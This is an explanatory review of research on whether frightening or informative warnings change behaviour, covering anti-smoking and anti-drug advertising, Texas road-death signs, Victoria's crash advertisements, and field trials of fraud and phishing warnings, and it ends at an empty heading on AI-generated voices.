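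The result is a serious reason not to try to frighten people into using condoms, especially as Albarracín later became a leading defender of fear appeals in general. But it does not prove that the frightening arguments caused the decline, because Earl and Albarracín compared different programmes, and those that used fear may have served different people or been worse in other ways. Counselling and testing also offers much more than a calmer message, since people learn whether they have the virus and talk to someone about what to do next.

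### Is it right to frighten people?

The most common ethical objection to fear campaigns is that they encourage contempt for people who already have the disease. Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon (2004) discuss this risk, along with the risks that health campaigns cause guilt and widen gaps between social groups. The objection came up again in 2010, when New York City's health department released *It's Never Just HIV*, an advertisement that warned gay men that people with HIV could also develop bone disease, dementia and anal cancer. GLAAD and Gay Men's Health Crisis asked the city to withdraw it because they thought it stigmatised people with HIV. The prominent AIDS activist Larry Kramer praised it for being honest and scary.

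Defenders of Tips can answer this objection more easily than the makers of the Reaper could. The people in the Tips advertisements chose to tell their own stories, and viewers learn their names and meet their families. A skeleton representing a disease gives viewers no reason to sympathise with people who have it. But a sympathetic story can still imply that the speaker is to blame for being ill, which may be painful for viewers with lung cancer.

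Frightening advertisements also distress people who never agreed to see them, including children and people who have already quit. Simon Chapman, an Australian public health researcher, argued in *Is It Unethical to Use Fear in Public Health Campaigns?* (2018) that fear can be justified when it helps to prevent serious harm. His argument is persuasive for smoking, where an unpleasant half-minute is trivial compared with the illness a smoker may avoid. It is less persuasive for a campaign that changes nobody's behaviour, because the distress then brings no benefit. The argument therefore depends on evidence that the campaign works and on a willingness to end the campaign if it doesn't.

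Another objection is that most of the fear falls on the people least able to follow the advice. A smoker with depression, little money and a partner who smokes may be just as frightened as a wealthy one but much less able to quit. In some support of this, Neff and colleagues (2014) found no clear increase in quit attempts among smokers who had not finished high school (odds ratio 0.87) or those with a mental health condition (0.98). But these groups were small enough that the study could have missed a real benefit, and an evaluation of the 2012 campaign found a larger effect among less educated smokers. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Tips consistently failed disadvantaged people.

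Defenders can also point out that poorer people suffer more from smoking, so a campaign that avoids upsetting them may leave them with more disease. This argument is much stronger when the campaign comes with practical help. A state that airs an old Tips advertisement after cutting its quitline still frightens smokers but offers them less of the help that made frightening them easier to justify.

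If a calm advertisement with the same phone number would persuade just as many people to quit, the distress caused by a frightening one would be hard to defend. None of these national evaluations compared the two kinds of campaign, so defenders of Tips can show that it prompted attempts to quit, but not that the fear was necessary.

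## Natural experiments with road-death signs, crash advertisements and methamphetamine advertisements

National campaigns are hard to evaluate because people who see more of the advertisements may differ from people who see fewer. A natural experiment can get round this problem because exposure to the message varies by time or place for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as an official's calendar or a state border. Nobody assigns the message at random, so researchers still have to show that the times or places with the message would otherwise have had the same results as those without it.

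### One week a month in Texas

In August 2012 the Texas transport department began showing the year's running total of road deaths on electronic highway signs, with messages such as "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". At least 28 American states have tried something similar since then. Most of them show the total when a sign has nothing more urgent to display, which tends to be when the roads are safer, so simply comparing crashes with the messages on and off would make the messages look more effective than they are. Texas instead showed the total only in the week before each monthly meeting of the state transport commission, and the date of that meeting should have no other connection with crashes.

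Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, used this schedule to compare crashes on the road just after each sign in campaign weeks and other weeks. For example, they compared 2pm to 3pm on Thursday 18 July 2013, in a campaign week, with the same hour on that month's other Thursdays, adjusting for rain and public holidays. The final paper, published in *Science* in 2022, uses data on 880 signs and on crashes from 2010 to 2017. Campaign weeks had 1.52% more crashes within 5 km of a sign and 1.35% more within 10 km, according to a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Do Electronic Signs Displaying Number of Traffic Fatalities Actually Cause More Crashes?*.

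Campaign weeks might have been more dangerous than other weeks anyway, so Hall and Madsen also looked for an increase in crashes where the message could not have caused one. They found none in the equivalent weeks between January 2010 and July 2012, before the campaign began, and none on the roads leading up to the signs. The result for earlier years is more convincing, because the test on approach roads could use only about a quarter of the signs, mostly in rural areas or on the edges of cities. The rest were left out because drivers approaching one sign have often just passed another.

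### From a campaign week to a message on display

The 1.35% understates the effect of a message that drivers could actually see, because most signs showed the death total for only part of a campaign week. Engineers gave priority to traffic incidents and missing-person alerts, and some signs never showed the total at all. In the sign records that Hall and Madsen obtained, the average sign displayed it for 19.3 minutes of each hour in campaign weeks and 1.2 minutes in other weeks. The difference is about 30% of the time. If the message caused all the extra crashes, and only while it was on display, its effect was:

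$$\frac{\text{increase in crashes in campaign weeks}}{\text{increase in share of time on display}} = \frac{1.35\%}{0.30} \approx 4.5\%$$

Similarly, if only 30% of the treatment group in a medical trial take their pills, the average benefit across the group will be much smaller than the benefit to those who take them.

The published estimate is also 4.5%, which Hall and Madsen compare to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. They calculate that the messages caused about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas. The figure for deaths is much weaker because they assume that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes. Only 0.58% of crashes killed anyone, and the margin of error for fatal crashes extends beyond 10% in both directions, so the study can't show whether the messages increased or reduced deaths.

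### Did the death totals distract drivers?

The economists Hall and Madsen suggest in *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers* (2022) that the messages make drivers anxious and take their attention off the road. They tested several consequences of this idea, and the table gives the results from the 2020 version of their paper.

| What distraction would predict | What they found | Other possible reasons |
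|---|---|---|
| Larger totals do more harm | Crashes rose most when the total was in the top quarter of its range, and fell when it was in the bottom quarter | The total grows through the year, so the season could matter |
| The harm shrinks when the count restarts | The effect fell by 11 percentage points between January, when signs show the previous year's total, and February | Traffic may differ between the two months |
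| Complicated roads suffer more | The effect was 2 to 3 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of complexity | Drivers on such roads also pass more signs |
| Drivers make small errors, such as drifting out of lane | Crashes involving several vehicles rose by 1.61%, with no clear change in single-vehicle crashes | Some drivers may brake when they see the sign |
| Other messages do less harm | Missing-person alerts had no clear effect (0.5%) | The estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small effect |

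The drop between January and February is the most persuasive result, because the displayed number changes far more than the roads or the weather do. However, the effect did not rise steadily through June, July and August, which Hall and Madsen tentatively attribute to school holidays and tourists. They also had no data on speed, so they couldn't rule out that some drivers slowed down to read the sign or in response to it, and others ran into them. Slowing down would be a sensible response to the warning, even if it caused crashes.

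Drivers do not seem to have got used to the messages, since the estimated effect was an increase in crashes in every year from 2013 to 2017 except 2016. They also did not drive more safely in the days after a campaign week, as they might have if the shock had taught them something. The University of Minnesota's *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* reports that crashes rose across the whole state during campaign weeks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, according to a footnote in the 2020 paper, almost all of the statewide effect comes from the equivalent weeks having been unusually safe before the campaign began.

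The Texas study is mainly evidence about warning people while they are busy with a dangerous task. The signs had no frightening imagery, and Hall and Madsen did not measure how drivers felt. They compared the death total with whatever the signs would otherwise have shown, such as travel times or nothing, rather than with a calm safety message. Their closest test of fear compared large totals with small ones in otherwise identical messages. A larger number may well be more frightening, but it may also just be more surprising.

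### Signs in Virginia and Michigan

Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, studied 352 signs in Virginia between June 2017 and the end of February 2020 and found no clear effect from milder slogans such as "Don't tweet from the driver's seat". Crashes were about as common near signs showing these slogans as near signs showing ordinary messages. This doesn't contradict the Texas result, partly because a joke about Twitter is much less alarming than a count of the dead, and partly because the Virginia estimates are imprecise. In the analysis that relied on the campaign calendar, which Virginia set months ahead, the margin of error was at least 19 percentage points either way, several times the 4.5% effect found in Texas.

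Cardazzi did find more crashes near signs that alternated between two or more screens of text, and suggests that this could explain part of the Texas result. That would require Texas engineers to have alternated the death total with other information. The total would fit on one screen, since a standard Texas sign has three lines of at least 15 characters, and alternating screens would not explain why larger totals did more harm. Cardazzi's figures also imply that crashes rise by about 45% while a multi-screen message is on display. An effect that large suggests that operators may have used longer messages when traffic was already worse, although Cardazzi found no matching increase in breakdowns or debris on the road.

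Savolainen, Gates and colleagues (2021) studied 202 signs in Michigan in *Effectiveness of Crash Fact/Safety Message Signs on Dynamic Message Signs*. They found no relationship between the number of days a year a sign showed a safety message and total crashes on the road beyond it between 2014 and 2018. The messages ranged from death totals to seat-belt reminders.

This null result is also compatible with the Texas estimate. The Michigan analysis estimated the effect of each extra percentage point of days with a message to within about 0.2% of crashes either way. If a message on permanent display increases crashes by 4.5%, each percentage point of display time adds 0.045%, which is too little for that analysis to detect.

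In the one apparently encouraging result from Savolainen and colleagues, there were 1.5% fewer speed-related crashes over the year for each extra percentage point of days with messages about speeding or tailgating. But one percentage point of a year is less than four days, so even preventing every speed-related crash on those days would have cut the annual total by only about 1%. Either the messages kept working long after they were taken down, or something else caused much of the fall. Savolainen and colleagues note that Michigan raised speed limits on many rural freeways in 2017, and that the related enforcement and publicity may have affected the results.

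The researchers also ran a roadside test of a Michigan law that requires drivers to slow down and, if possible, change lanes when they pass a stationary emergency or service vehicle. They had either a police car or a transport department vehicle park on the shoulder with its lights on, and varied the message on a sign that drivers passed first. Many more drivers obeyed the law when the vehicle was a police car, whatever the sign showed. Messages about the law hardly affected lane changes, though they made drivers somewhat more likely to keep to the speed limit. In a separate test, messages about speeding had almost no effect on speed.

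Savolainen and colleagues recommend combining such messages with enforcement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022) also advises against relying on the messages alone.

Drivers have more faith in the signs. In a Michigan survey by the same team, 60% of respondents said that a statewide death total would probably change how they drove. *Effects of Nontraditional Messages in Dynamic Message Signs on Improving Safety* (Zhai and Ouyang, 2024) reports that Virginia researchers showed 80 unconventional safety messages to 300 drivers. The drivers thought that all types would work, particularly those that aroused negative emotions or gave statistics. The crash data don't support this confidence and suggest that, as with cigarette packs, people's opinion of a warning is a poor guide to its effect.

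No one appears to have repeated the Texas comparison in another state, so the estimate of the effect's size comes from one state. More recent studies address different questions. *Effectiveness of Variable Message Signs on Utah Roadways* (2025) reports that drivers went 0.23 miles per hour faster when signs displayed messages to slow down for winter weather, a difference too small to matter. Zhai and Ouyang tested messages on a small group of students in an online driving game. Unemotional messages discouraged speeding, while negative ones encouraged players to wear seat belts at lower speeds. But this was a pilot study, and the players were in no physical danger.

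### Crash advertisements and police in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria combined frightening advertisements with enforcement. In December 1989 its Transport Accident Commission (TAC), the public insurer that pays for treating people injured on the roads, launched a series of graphic television advertisements. The first showed a drunk driver and his badly injured girlfriend in a hospital emergency department, with the slogan "If you drink, then drive, you're a bloody idiot". Around the same time, police greatly expanded random breath testing, using conspicuous "booze buses", and the state began a large speed-camera programme.

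Road deaths in Victoria fell by almost half, from 776 in 1989 to 396 in 1992. The advertisements became famous and road-safety agencies elsewhere copied their style, but policing was at least as plausible an explanation for the fall. The state also cut the speed limit on rural freeways in 1989, and a severe recession soon reduced driving and drinking.

Max Cameron and colleagues at Monash University (1993) tried to separate these causes by comparing monthly crashes with monthly levels of TAC advertising, adjusting for enforcement and the economy. They concluded that advertising about drink-driving and speeding had helped reduce serious crashes. Michael White and colleagues (2000) re-examined this work for South Australia's transport department and found the evidence for an effect of advertising unconvincing.

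The dispute is hard to settle because the TAC designed much of its advertising to support police operations. Suppose crashes were 20% lower in every month with both heavy advertising and heavy policing, and unchanged in every month with neither. Policing, advertising or any combination of the two could explain the drop. To separate their effects, researchers need months with heavy advertising but little policing, or the reverse. If there are few such months, the answer depends heavily on how the statistical model treats them and on assumptions such as how long viewers remember an advertisement.

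There may be no correct way to divide the fall between advertising and police breath tests, because each may depend on the other. An advertisement about breath tests can make drivers think they are likely to be caught, but they will stop believing it if they never see a booze bus. Police tests also deter more people if everyone has heard about them.

Even a reliable estimate of the advertising's effect would not show that fear of a crash caused it. Some viewers may have driven more carefully because they feared losing their licence, not because the hospital scene frightened them. Laboratory experiments give some support to that explanation, since threatening messages frightened participants a great deal but had no significant effect on their driving. Victoria's experience is good evidence that policing and publicity together can reduce road deaths, but it does little to show that gruesome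 advertisements can do so alone.

### The Montana Meth Project

Montana offers a better test of gruesome advertising, because similar states nearby were not running its campaign at the time. The Montana Meth Project began in 2005 with private money, much of it from the software entrepreneur Thomas Siebel, and later received public funding. Its slogan was "Not Even Once", and it mainly targeted 12- to 17-year-olds who had never used methamphetamine. In one advertisement, described by the National Communication Association, a girl getting ready to go out steps into the shower and finds blood and a naked addict, whom she recognises as her future self.

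Evaluations found that the advertisements reached 70% to 90% of Montana's teenagers three to five times a week. Some were so graphic that officials asked for them to run only after 7pm. Siebel also released new ones in waves to keep viewers from tiring of them, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unselling Meth*. If the national anti-drug campaign failed because teenagers saw too few advertisements or found them too tame, this one should have done better.

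The methamphetamine campaign's sponsors, quoted by the blog The Skeptical OB, claimed that use of the drug had fallen by 45% among teenagers and 72% among adults, and that crime related to it had fallen by 62%. Other states, including Arizona, Idaho and Illinois, soon launched versions of the campaign.

David Erceg-Hurn, then a doctoral student in clinical psychology, challenged these claims in a 2008 review, *Drugs, money, and graphic ads*. He found no evidence that the advertisements had caused the fall in drug use. Methamphetamine use had been declining for at least six years before the campaign began, according to a passage from the review quoted in Reason's *The Real Surprise*. Erceg-Hurn also found that some of the project's own survey results showed increased acceptance of methamphetamine use and reduced belief that drugs were dangerous. According to the review, the project had put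 unfavourable results in the appendices of its reports. The Flathead Beacon reported that the project's administrators called the review misleading.

These surveys compared attitudes in Montana before and after the advertisements, and attitudes might have changed anyway, so they are poor evidence that the campaign did harm. The fall in drug use is poor evidence of a benefit for much the same reason. Erceg-Hurn's case against the sponsors' claims is much stronger than the case that the advertisements backfired.

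An invented example shows why the earlier trend matters. Suppose the share of teenagers who have used a drug falls from 8% to 5% in a state with advertisements, and from 9% to 6% in a similar state without them. Use fell by three percentage points in both states, so the comparison provides no evidence that the advertisements reduced it, even though the sponsors could truthfully announce a fall of more than a third.

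The economist D. Mark Anderson made this kind of comparison using surveys of high school students from 1999 to 2009. The University of Washington's *New research shows massive ad campaign didn't reduce meth use* (2010) explains that Anderson chose Wyoming and North Dakota because their populations resembled Montana's and neither had an anti-methamphetamine project until 2008. Methamphetamine use fell at roughly the same rate in all three states, and Anderson found no discernible effect of the Montana campaign. He also found none in records of drug treatment admissions among people aged 15 to 29. Anderson suggests that increased policing before the campaign, or word of mouth about the drug, more likely explains the decline.

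A comparison of so few states could miss a modest benefit, so Anderson and David Elsea (2015) repeated the analysis with surveys up to 2011, by which time eight states had run versions of the campaign. Most of their estimates again showed no statistically significant effect on teenagers' methamphetamine use. They found some evidence of a reduction among white students, which could be a real benefit or a chance result in one subgroup.

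Most of the audience didn't use drugs, as in the national anti-drug campaign, so the Montana results are strongest as evidence against the large reductions that the sponsors claimed. They can't show whether calmer advertisements would have done any better, because none of the states compared ran calmer ones for the same audience.

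## Field trials of warnings about fraud

Most fraud warnings inform people rather than frighten them. A typical bank notice describes a trick and tells customers to hang up, without showing anyone in distress. Trials of such notices test whether warnings work at all and how long the effect lasts, but very few test fear. Some of the trials have a strength that is rare in research on fear appeals, because they recorded what people did when another scam, real or simulated, reached them weeks or months later.

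Few field trials have tested warnings about fraud. POST, the British Parliament's office of science and technology, describes the published evidence on fraud against individuals as limited. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has a Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group. In *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), the group found so few direct tests of scam warnings that it also drew on research about health messages.

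### Warning people who have already paid

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial with the best measure of behaviour, which was conducted by post with the US Postal Inspection Service. Postal inspectors detain envelopes of money mailed to suspected scammers, and the return addresses show who sent them. The researchers randomly divided these addresses into three groups.

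One group received a letter saying that they had sent money to an address under investigation and that criminals had probably added their details to a shared list, with examples of scam mail on the back. Another group received the same letter with a brochure inviting them to become "Fraud Fighters", then four more mailings, including a newspaper with other victims' stories and a crossword. A third group received nothing. None of the materials called the recipient a "victim", because the researchers thought the word might threaten people's self-image and make the warning backfire.

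Inspectors kept detaining envelopes for four months, and the researchers checked them for the same addresses. The full project report, *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023), gives the number of people in each group who paid again. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from those numbers.

| Group | Addresses | Sent money to another scammer | Reduction, in percentage points (95% interval) |
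|---|---|---|---|
| No mailing | 766 | 28.6% | – |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% | 2.4 (−2.1 to 6.8) |
| Letter and further mailings | 724 | 23.5% | 5.1 (0.7 to 9.6) |

The five-point reduction from the longer campaign is equivalent to a d of about 0.15, close to the effect of pictorial cigarette warnings on quit attempts. It was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but would not have been under a common correction for comparing two treatments with the same control group, which requires a p-value below 0.025.

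The trial does not show that several mailings work better than one. The two treated groups differed by 2.7 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. The timing also favoured the longer campaign, because its last mailing went out in early May and monitoring ended in late July, so its effect had less than three months to fade. The researchers had planned for 10,000 addresses, which might have settled the question, but the inspectors supplied only 2,857 usable ones, and some of those proved undeliverable.

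Many recipients seem to have forgotten the letter or never noticed it. About a quarter of the households answered a survey that summer. Among these, only 31% of those sent one letter and 36% of those sent the full set remembered it. (The report's text gives the share who remembered it as about 60%, but its table gives roughly that figure for those who did not.) If the letter works only on people who take it in, its effect on them must be larger than the average for the whole group.

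The people in this trial were also far from typical. Three quarters of the addresses appeared in records that inspectors had seized from four mail-scam businesses operating between 1999 and 2018. Among the 274 addresses with only one known payment, about 9% of the control group paid again, compared with 6.5% in each treated group, a difference of a couple of people. A similar letter to the general public would have even fewer payments to prevent.

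Whether the campaign justifies its postage depends on whether it stops people from paying scammers repeatedly. If it reduces the share of households that pay a scammer over four months by five percentage points, 20 households have to receive the full set, 100 mailings in all, for one fewer to pay. In the seized records, the average payment to a sweepstakes scam was $24, but people who had paid more than 20 times had lost an average of $1,771. Langton and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in how many times people paid.

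### Specific and general warnings

A warning about a specific scam may prompt a firmer response than a general warning, but its effect may also fade sooner. Susanne Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested this by telephone with 895 past victims of fraud. Volunteers warned some of them about the scam the researchers planned to imitate, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, a researcher posing as a telemarketer offered to help them apply for a government grant, for a fee of $279.

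The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* reports that people were less likely to accept a scam offer without hesitation if they had been warned about either the same scam or a different one. Those warned about the same scam were more likely to refuse outright, while those warned about a different one were more likely to accept with some scepticism. Both warnings worked after two weeks, but only the warning about a different scam still worked after four.

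Perhaps people soon forget the details of a scam but stay suspicious of callers for longer. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers called different people at two and four weeks, which made each group smaller. The outcome was also less serious than losing money, because people who accepted had agreed only to receive a package with an invoice, which some might never have paid.

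### Decay and reminders

An experiment on investment fraud gives the clearest evidence that people forget what they learn from a warning. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, the same lesson as text, or no lesson. The lesson described five sales techniques common in fraud: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming many others have already invested, creating urgency, and offering gifts so people feel obliged to buy.

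Participants then saw two fraudulent investment offers and a genuine one. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in each if they had the money.

| Lesson | Average rating of fraudulent offers | Average rating of genuine offer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

Without a lesson, people found the frauds slightly more attractive than the real investment. The text lesson reduced their interest in the frauds by 2.4 points and in the real investment by 0.6. So the lesson made people a little more suspicious of investments in general, but mostly it helped them tell frauds from real investments. Video had no clear advantage over text.

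Six months later, people who had received only one lesson were no better at resisting the frauds than those who had received none. But the half of the treated participants who had also received a reminder after three months were still less willing to invest in the fraudulent offers, and no less willing to invest in the genuine ones.

People who got the reminder took the six-month test only three months after their last lesson, because the reminder was a full second lesson in whichever format they had not already seen. Saying simply that the effect lasted six months would therefore be misleading. Burke and colleagues did not test anyone at three months, and the effect of a single lesson might have lasted that long. To find out whether the first lesson added anything, they would have needed another group whose only lesson came at three months.

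The lesson may also have helped confident investors more, and its effects were larger among people with more financial knowledge and higher cognitive ability. At six months, less knowledgeable people who had received only the text rated their chance of losing money on the frauds lower than similar people who had received no lesson did. This result from one subgroup could be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a written warning on the people who most need it.

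Other studies found that the effects faded even faster. The FTC's advisory group describes a small experiment by Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues (2016), in which people received a leaflet about fake technical support calls. Two weeks later, they were no better at resisting a staged call than people who hadn't received it. Another study found that the benefits of security training disappeared within a month. These studies used different lessons and tests, so they don't show how quickly such effects fade in general, but they offer little support for warning people once a year.

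### Messages to everyone

Governments and banks usually can't choose an audience of known victims or make people sit through a lesson. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent a short message through its online banking portal to clients over 40. The bank warned that criminals were phoning customers and posing as the bank, the police or the tax authorities, and advised clients to hang up and contact the bank if a caller asked for personal information or login codes.

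Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024), in *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, compared fraud among clients who did and didn't receive the message, in the six months before and after it. They also compared clients on either side of the age limit. Neither comparison showed a significant effect. The message was relevant, since 149 of the 247 fraud victims in the data had fallen for telephone scams.

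But 247 victims are too few to rule out a useful effect. The main comparison depends on four numbers: victims with and without the message, before and after it. Even if the victims divided evenly, each number would be only about 62. The standard error of the estimated change in fraud, on a logarithmic scale, would then be at least:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{62} + \frac{1}{62} + \frac{1}{62} + \frac{1}{62}} \approx 0.25$$

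By this rough calculation, the Danish study would have needed an observed fall of about 39% for a statistically significant result, and a true fall of about 50% for an 80% chance of detecting an effect. The postal campaign in the United States reduced the share of people who paid again by 18%, and the Danish study would probably have missed an effect of that size. The comparison of clients close to the age limit was even less able to detect an effect, because it included only 37 victims.

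Many clients may also have ignored the message. Jensen and colleagues point out that people may not notice an awareness campaign. If 40% of the clients read the message and their risk fell by 18%, fraud among all the clients who were sent it would fall by only about 7%. A null result in the whole group could therefore mean either that the message doesn't work or that few people read it.

The study makes a large benefit unlikely, which is useful for a bank deciding whether one message is enough, but it doesn't justify the researchers' broader conclusion that mass messages have little effect on fraud. One of the bank's own fraud experts also pointed out a problem with the message itself, remarking that it is odd for a bank or the police to tell people not to trust callers from a bank or the police.

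Britain's Stop! Think Fraud campaign was much larger. The Home Office launched it in 2024 with television, radio, social media and outdoor advertisements, and a website with advice. According to Creative Salon, an advertising publication, the outdoor advertisements showed colourful portraits of people being scammed, with text explaining how each fraud worked. The main advice was to stop and think before responding.

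In April 2024, Modern Civil Service's *Stop! Think Fraud* reported that a full evaluation of the campaign's first phase was under way. The results come from an account by BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection technology. According to that account, 96% of people were exposed to the campaign and 65% remembered it when prompted. In experiments, exposure reduced the number of people who fell for scams by 27% immediately and by 8% six weeks later.

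If the effect declined at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half weeks. This is a rough estimate because it relies on two figures without margins of error. BioCatch does not explain what counted as falling for a scam in the experiments, or whether the percentages are relative reductions or percentage points. The figures describe people whom researchers had shown the material, so they don't measure a fall in fraud across Britain.

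BioCatch argues that the public would need to see the campaign about every four weeks, and that it lost its momentum after the change of government in July 2024. The need for repetition follows from the figures, but repetition also increases the risk of wear-out. The claim about lost momentum needs some qualification, because the charity Crimestoppers reported that the campaign was continuing in March 2025. BioCatch also has a commercial interest in concluding that advertising can't replace technical protection, although the evidence on decay supports that conclusion.

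A randomised trial now under way should provide better evidence. It compares letters, a video, a website and telephone calls for 2,000 to 3,000 fraud victims in England and Wales, according to the College of Policing.

### Practice and phishing training

People may remember a response better if they have practised it. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an audio game in Uganda with 27,162 users of mobile money, which lets people send and store money by phone. Players heard a story about a couple running a small business, pressed keys to choose how to respond to suspicious calls, and heard what happened next. The game taught them to stop, check through a trusted channel and then act.

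Six to nine months later, trained users were losing 20% less money to fraud. They also saved more through mobile money, which suggests the training did not scare them away from the service. Text messages with fraud advice had almost no effect on people who had not played, changing a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and practices by a d of 0.026. Among those who had played, the same messages increased fraud complaints to the regulator by 0.36 percentage points, from about 0.7%.

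Bird and Mazer conclude that practice works and warnings alone do not. Their results support this for the text messages they sent, but a game also holds people's attention longer than a text message does. A fairer test of practice itself would compare the game with an equally long and engaging story in which listeners made no choices.

A British experiment comes closer to comparing practice with reading. Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave each of 4,201 adults either a game about romance scams, written guidance or information on another subject. The game improved people's ability to spot these scams more than the guidance did, and its effect was still significant after four weeks. Players did not become more suspicious of genuine messages.

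Practice at spotting fraud has been much less successful in the workplace. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links, and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested this method with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system. They sent ten fake emails over eight months and randomly varied which training, if any, people saw after clicking.

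Ho and colleagues found that trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update a password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. There was no significant link between how recently staff had completed their annual security course and whether they clicked, although the timing of the course was not randomised.

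Lack of attention may explain much of the failure. About three quarters of the people who saw the lesson spent a minute or less on it, and many closed it immediately. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful employees to begin with. The games in Uganda and Britain may have done better partly because people played them properly, whereas a hospital worker who clicks on a fake email is usually in the middle of another task.

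### Does fear help?

The FTC's advisory group found only one trial of frightening imagery against fraud, in research published by AARP in 2003. Participants learned to imagine a man in a black ski mask at the door, asking for money, whenever a telemarketer called. The image did not make them less likely to respond to a later fraudulent offer. People who made their own plan for ending such a call did become less likely to respond. Similarly, in the tetanus experiment at Yale, a map and a timetable led students to get vaccinated, but extra fear did not.

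An online experiment by René van Bavel and colleagues (2019) tested the use of fear in computer security on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some saw a warning about what could happen if they behaved insecurely, some saw advice on reducing the risk, and some saw both. The warning and the advice each made people behave more securely, but the advice had a significantly larger effect. Adding the warning to the advice brought no further improvement.

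That experiment is close to the comparison a fraud campaign needs, because it tested the same advice with and without a threat. The result fits Rogers's protection motivation theory if the participants already understood the danger and only needed to know what to do. But the threat was a short on-screen notice, and the setting was a mock online shop. Insecure behaviour made a simulated cyberattack more likely, and participants who suffered one lost only part of their payment for taking part. A more vivid warning about an unfamiliar crime might have a different effect.

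Fear appeals have also produced large changes in how people choose passwords. Jeffrey Jenkins and colleagues (2014) designed a system that used people's typing rhythm to detect when they were probably reusing an old password. About 88% of those who then received a fear appeal created a unique password, compared with 4% of those who received no message. The result shows that a well-timed warning can be very effective, but not that fear was necessary, because the comparison group received no message rather than a calm one.

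Anthony Vance and colleagues (2013) compared ways of encouraging stronger passwords on the registration page of a real website, with 354 users from 65 countries. Users chose significantly stronger passwords when they saw an interactive fear appeal that responded to the password as they typed. A fixed fear appeal and an ordinary password-strength meter had no significant effect. The interactive feedback may have made the threat more personal and shown people when they had done enough to reduce it.

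Password warnings have an advantage over fraud warnings because people can follow the advice immediately and can see on the computer whether they have succeeded. Someone who reads a warning about fake calls has to wait for one, then recognise it without help.

### Warnings during the scam

People forget earlier warnings, which is a reason to warn them just before they pay, but by then the fraudster may already have their attention and trust. In an experiment described in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, a warning before a misleading advertisement made people see the advertisement as more manipulative only if they were thinking carefully about its content. People relying on superficial impressions did not benefit, apparently because they failed to recall the warning.

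This could explain why someone who knows about fake emergencies still pays a caller who sounds like a sobbing relative. But the experiment used an advertisement rather than a frightening call, so it can't show how many victims would have remembered a warning if they had been calmer.

Fraudsters can also prepare victims to disregard a warning. The FTC's advisory group cites a 2023 study by Marguerite DeLiema and colleagues in which people who had paid scammers with gift cards described seeing warning signs in the shop that the scammers had told them to ignore. In an experiment by Marianne Junger and colleagues (2017), a friendly researcher in a shopping area asked people to complete a questionnaire. Each page began with a warning never to share personal or bank information, but the warning did not make people significantly less likely to write down their bank account number.

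People also get used to warnings that appear often. A bank that shows the same message before every transfer will mostly be warning customers who are paying a plumber or a friend. They learn to click through it, and may do the same when a payment is fraudulent. Showing the message only for unusual payments should slow the formation of this habit, but the bank then has to identify which payments are suspicious.

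### Making banks pay

Governments can instead give banks a stronger reason to stop fraudulent payments. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment firms to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The firms that send and receive the money share the cost. The regulator also publishes figures on how well firms prevent such fraud and compensate victims.

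The regulator commissioned an evaluation of the first year, Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* (2026). It reports that losses through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year, which implies a fall from about £350 million to £275 million. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Payment firms reported introducing stronger controls on outgoing and incoming transfers.

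The rules cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, including the cost of handling claims. Subtracting this from the reduction in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. That benefit would disappear if criminals moved between a quarter and two fifths of the prevented fraud to other channels. Frontier Economics thinks the benefits probably exceeded the costs even after allowing for such a shift, but considers the longer-term effects uncertain.

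This is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would provide, because the rules applied to the whole country at once. Fraud fell most at firms that had previously had the highest rates. The rules may have led these firms to improve, but firms also tend to improve after an unusually bad year without any new rule. Some of the new controls may themselves have been warnings to customers, so the evaluation doesn't directly compare technology with customer vigilance.

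Even so, the measured outcome was money lost across a national payment system, and none of the warning trials measured anything comparable. A bank can also delay a suspicious transfer for a customer who has never seen a warning or has forgotten it. Ho and colleagues similarly recommended that hospitals rely more on technical protection, such as password managers that don't fill in a password on a fake website.

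Payment rules protect people only when they pay through a channel the rules cover. Reimbursement for bank transfers would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, who gave $15,000 in cash to a courier. Her bank might have questioned the withdrawal, but after that only she or someone close to her could have stopped the payment.

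## Experiments on warnings about AI-generated voices and video

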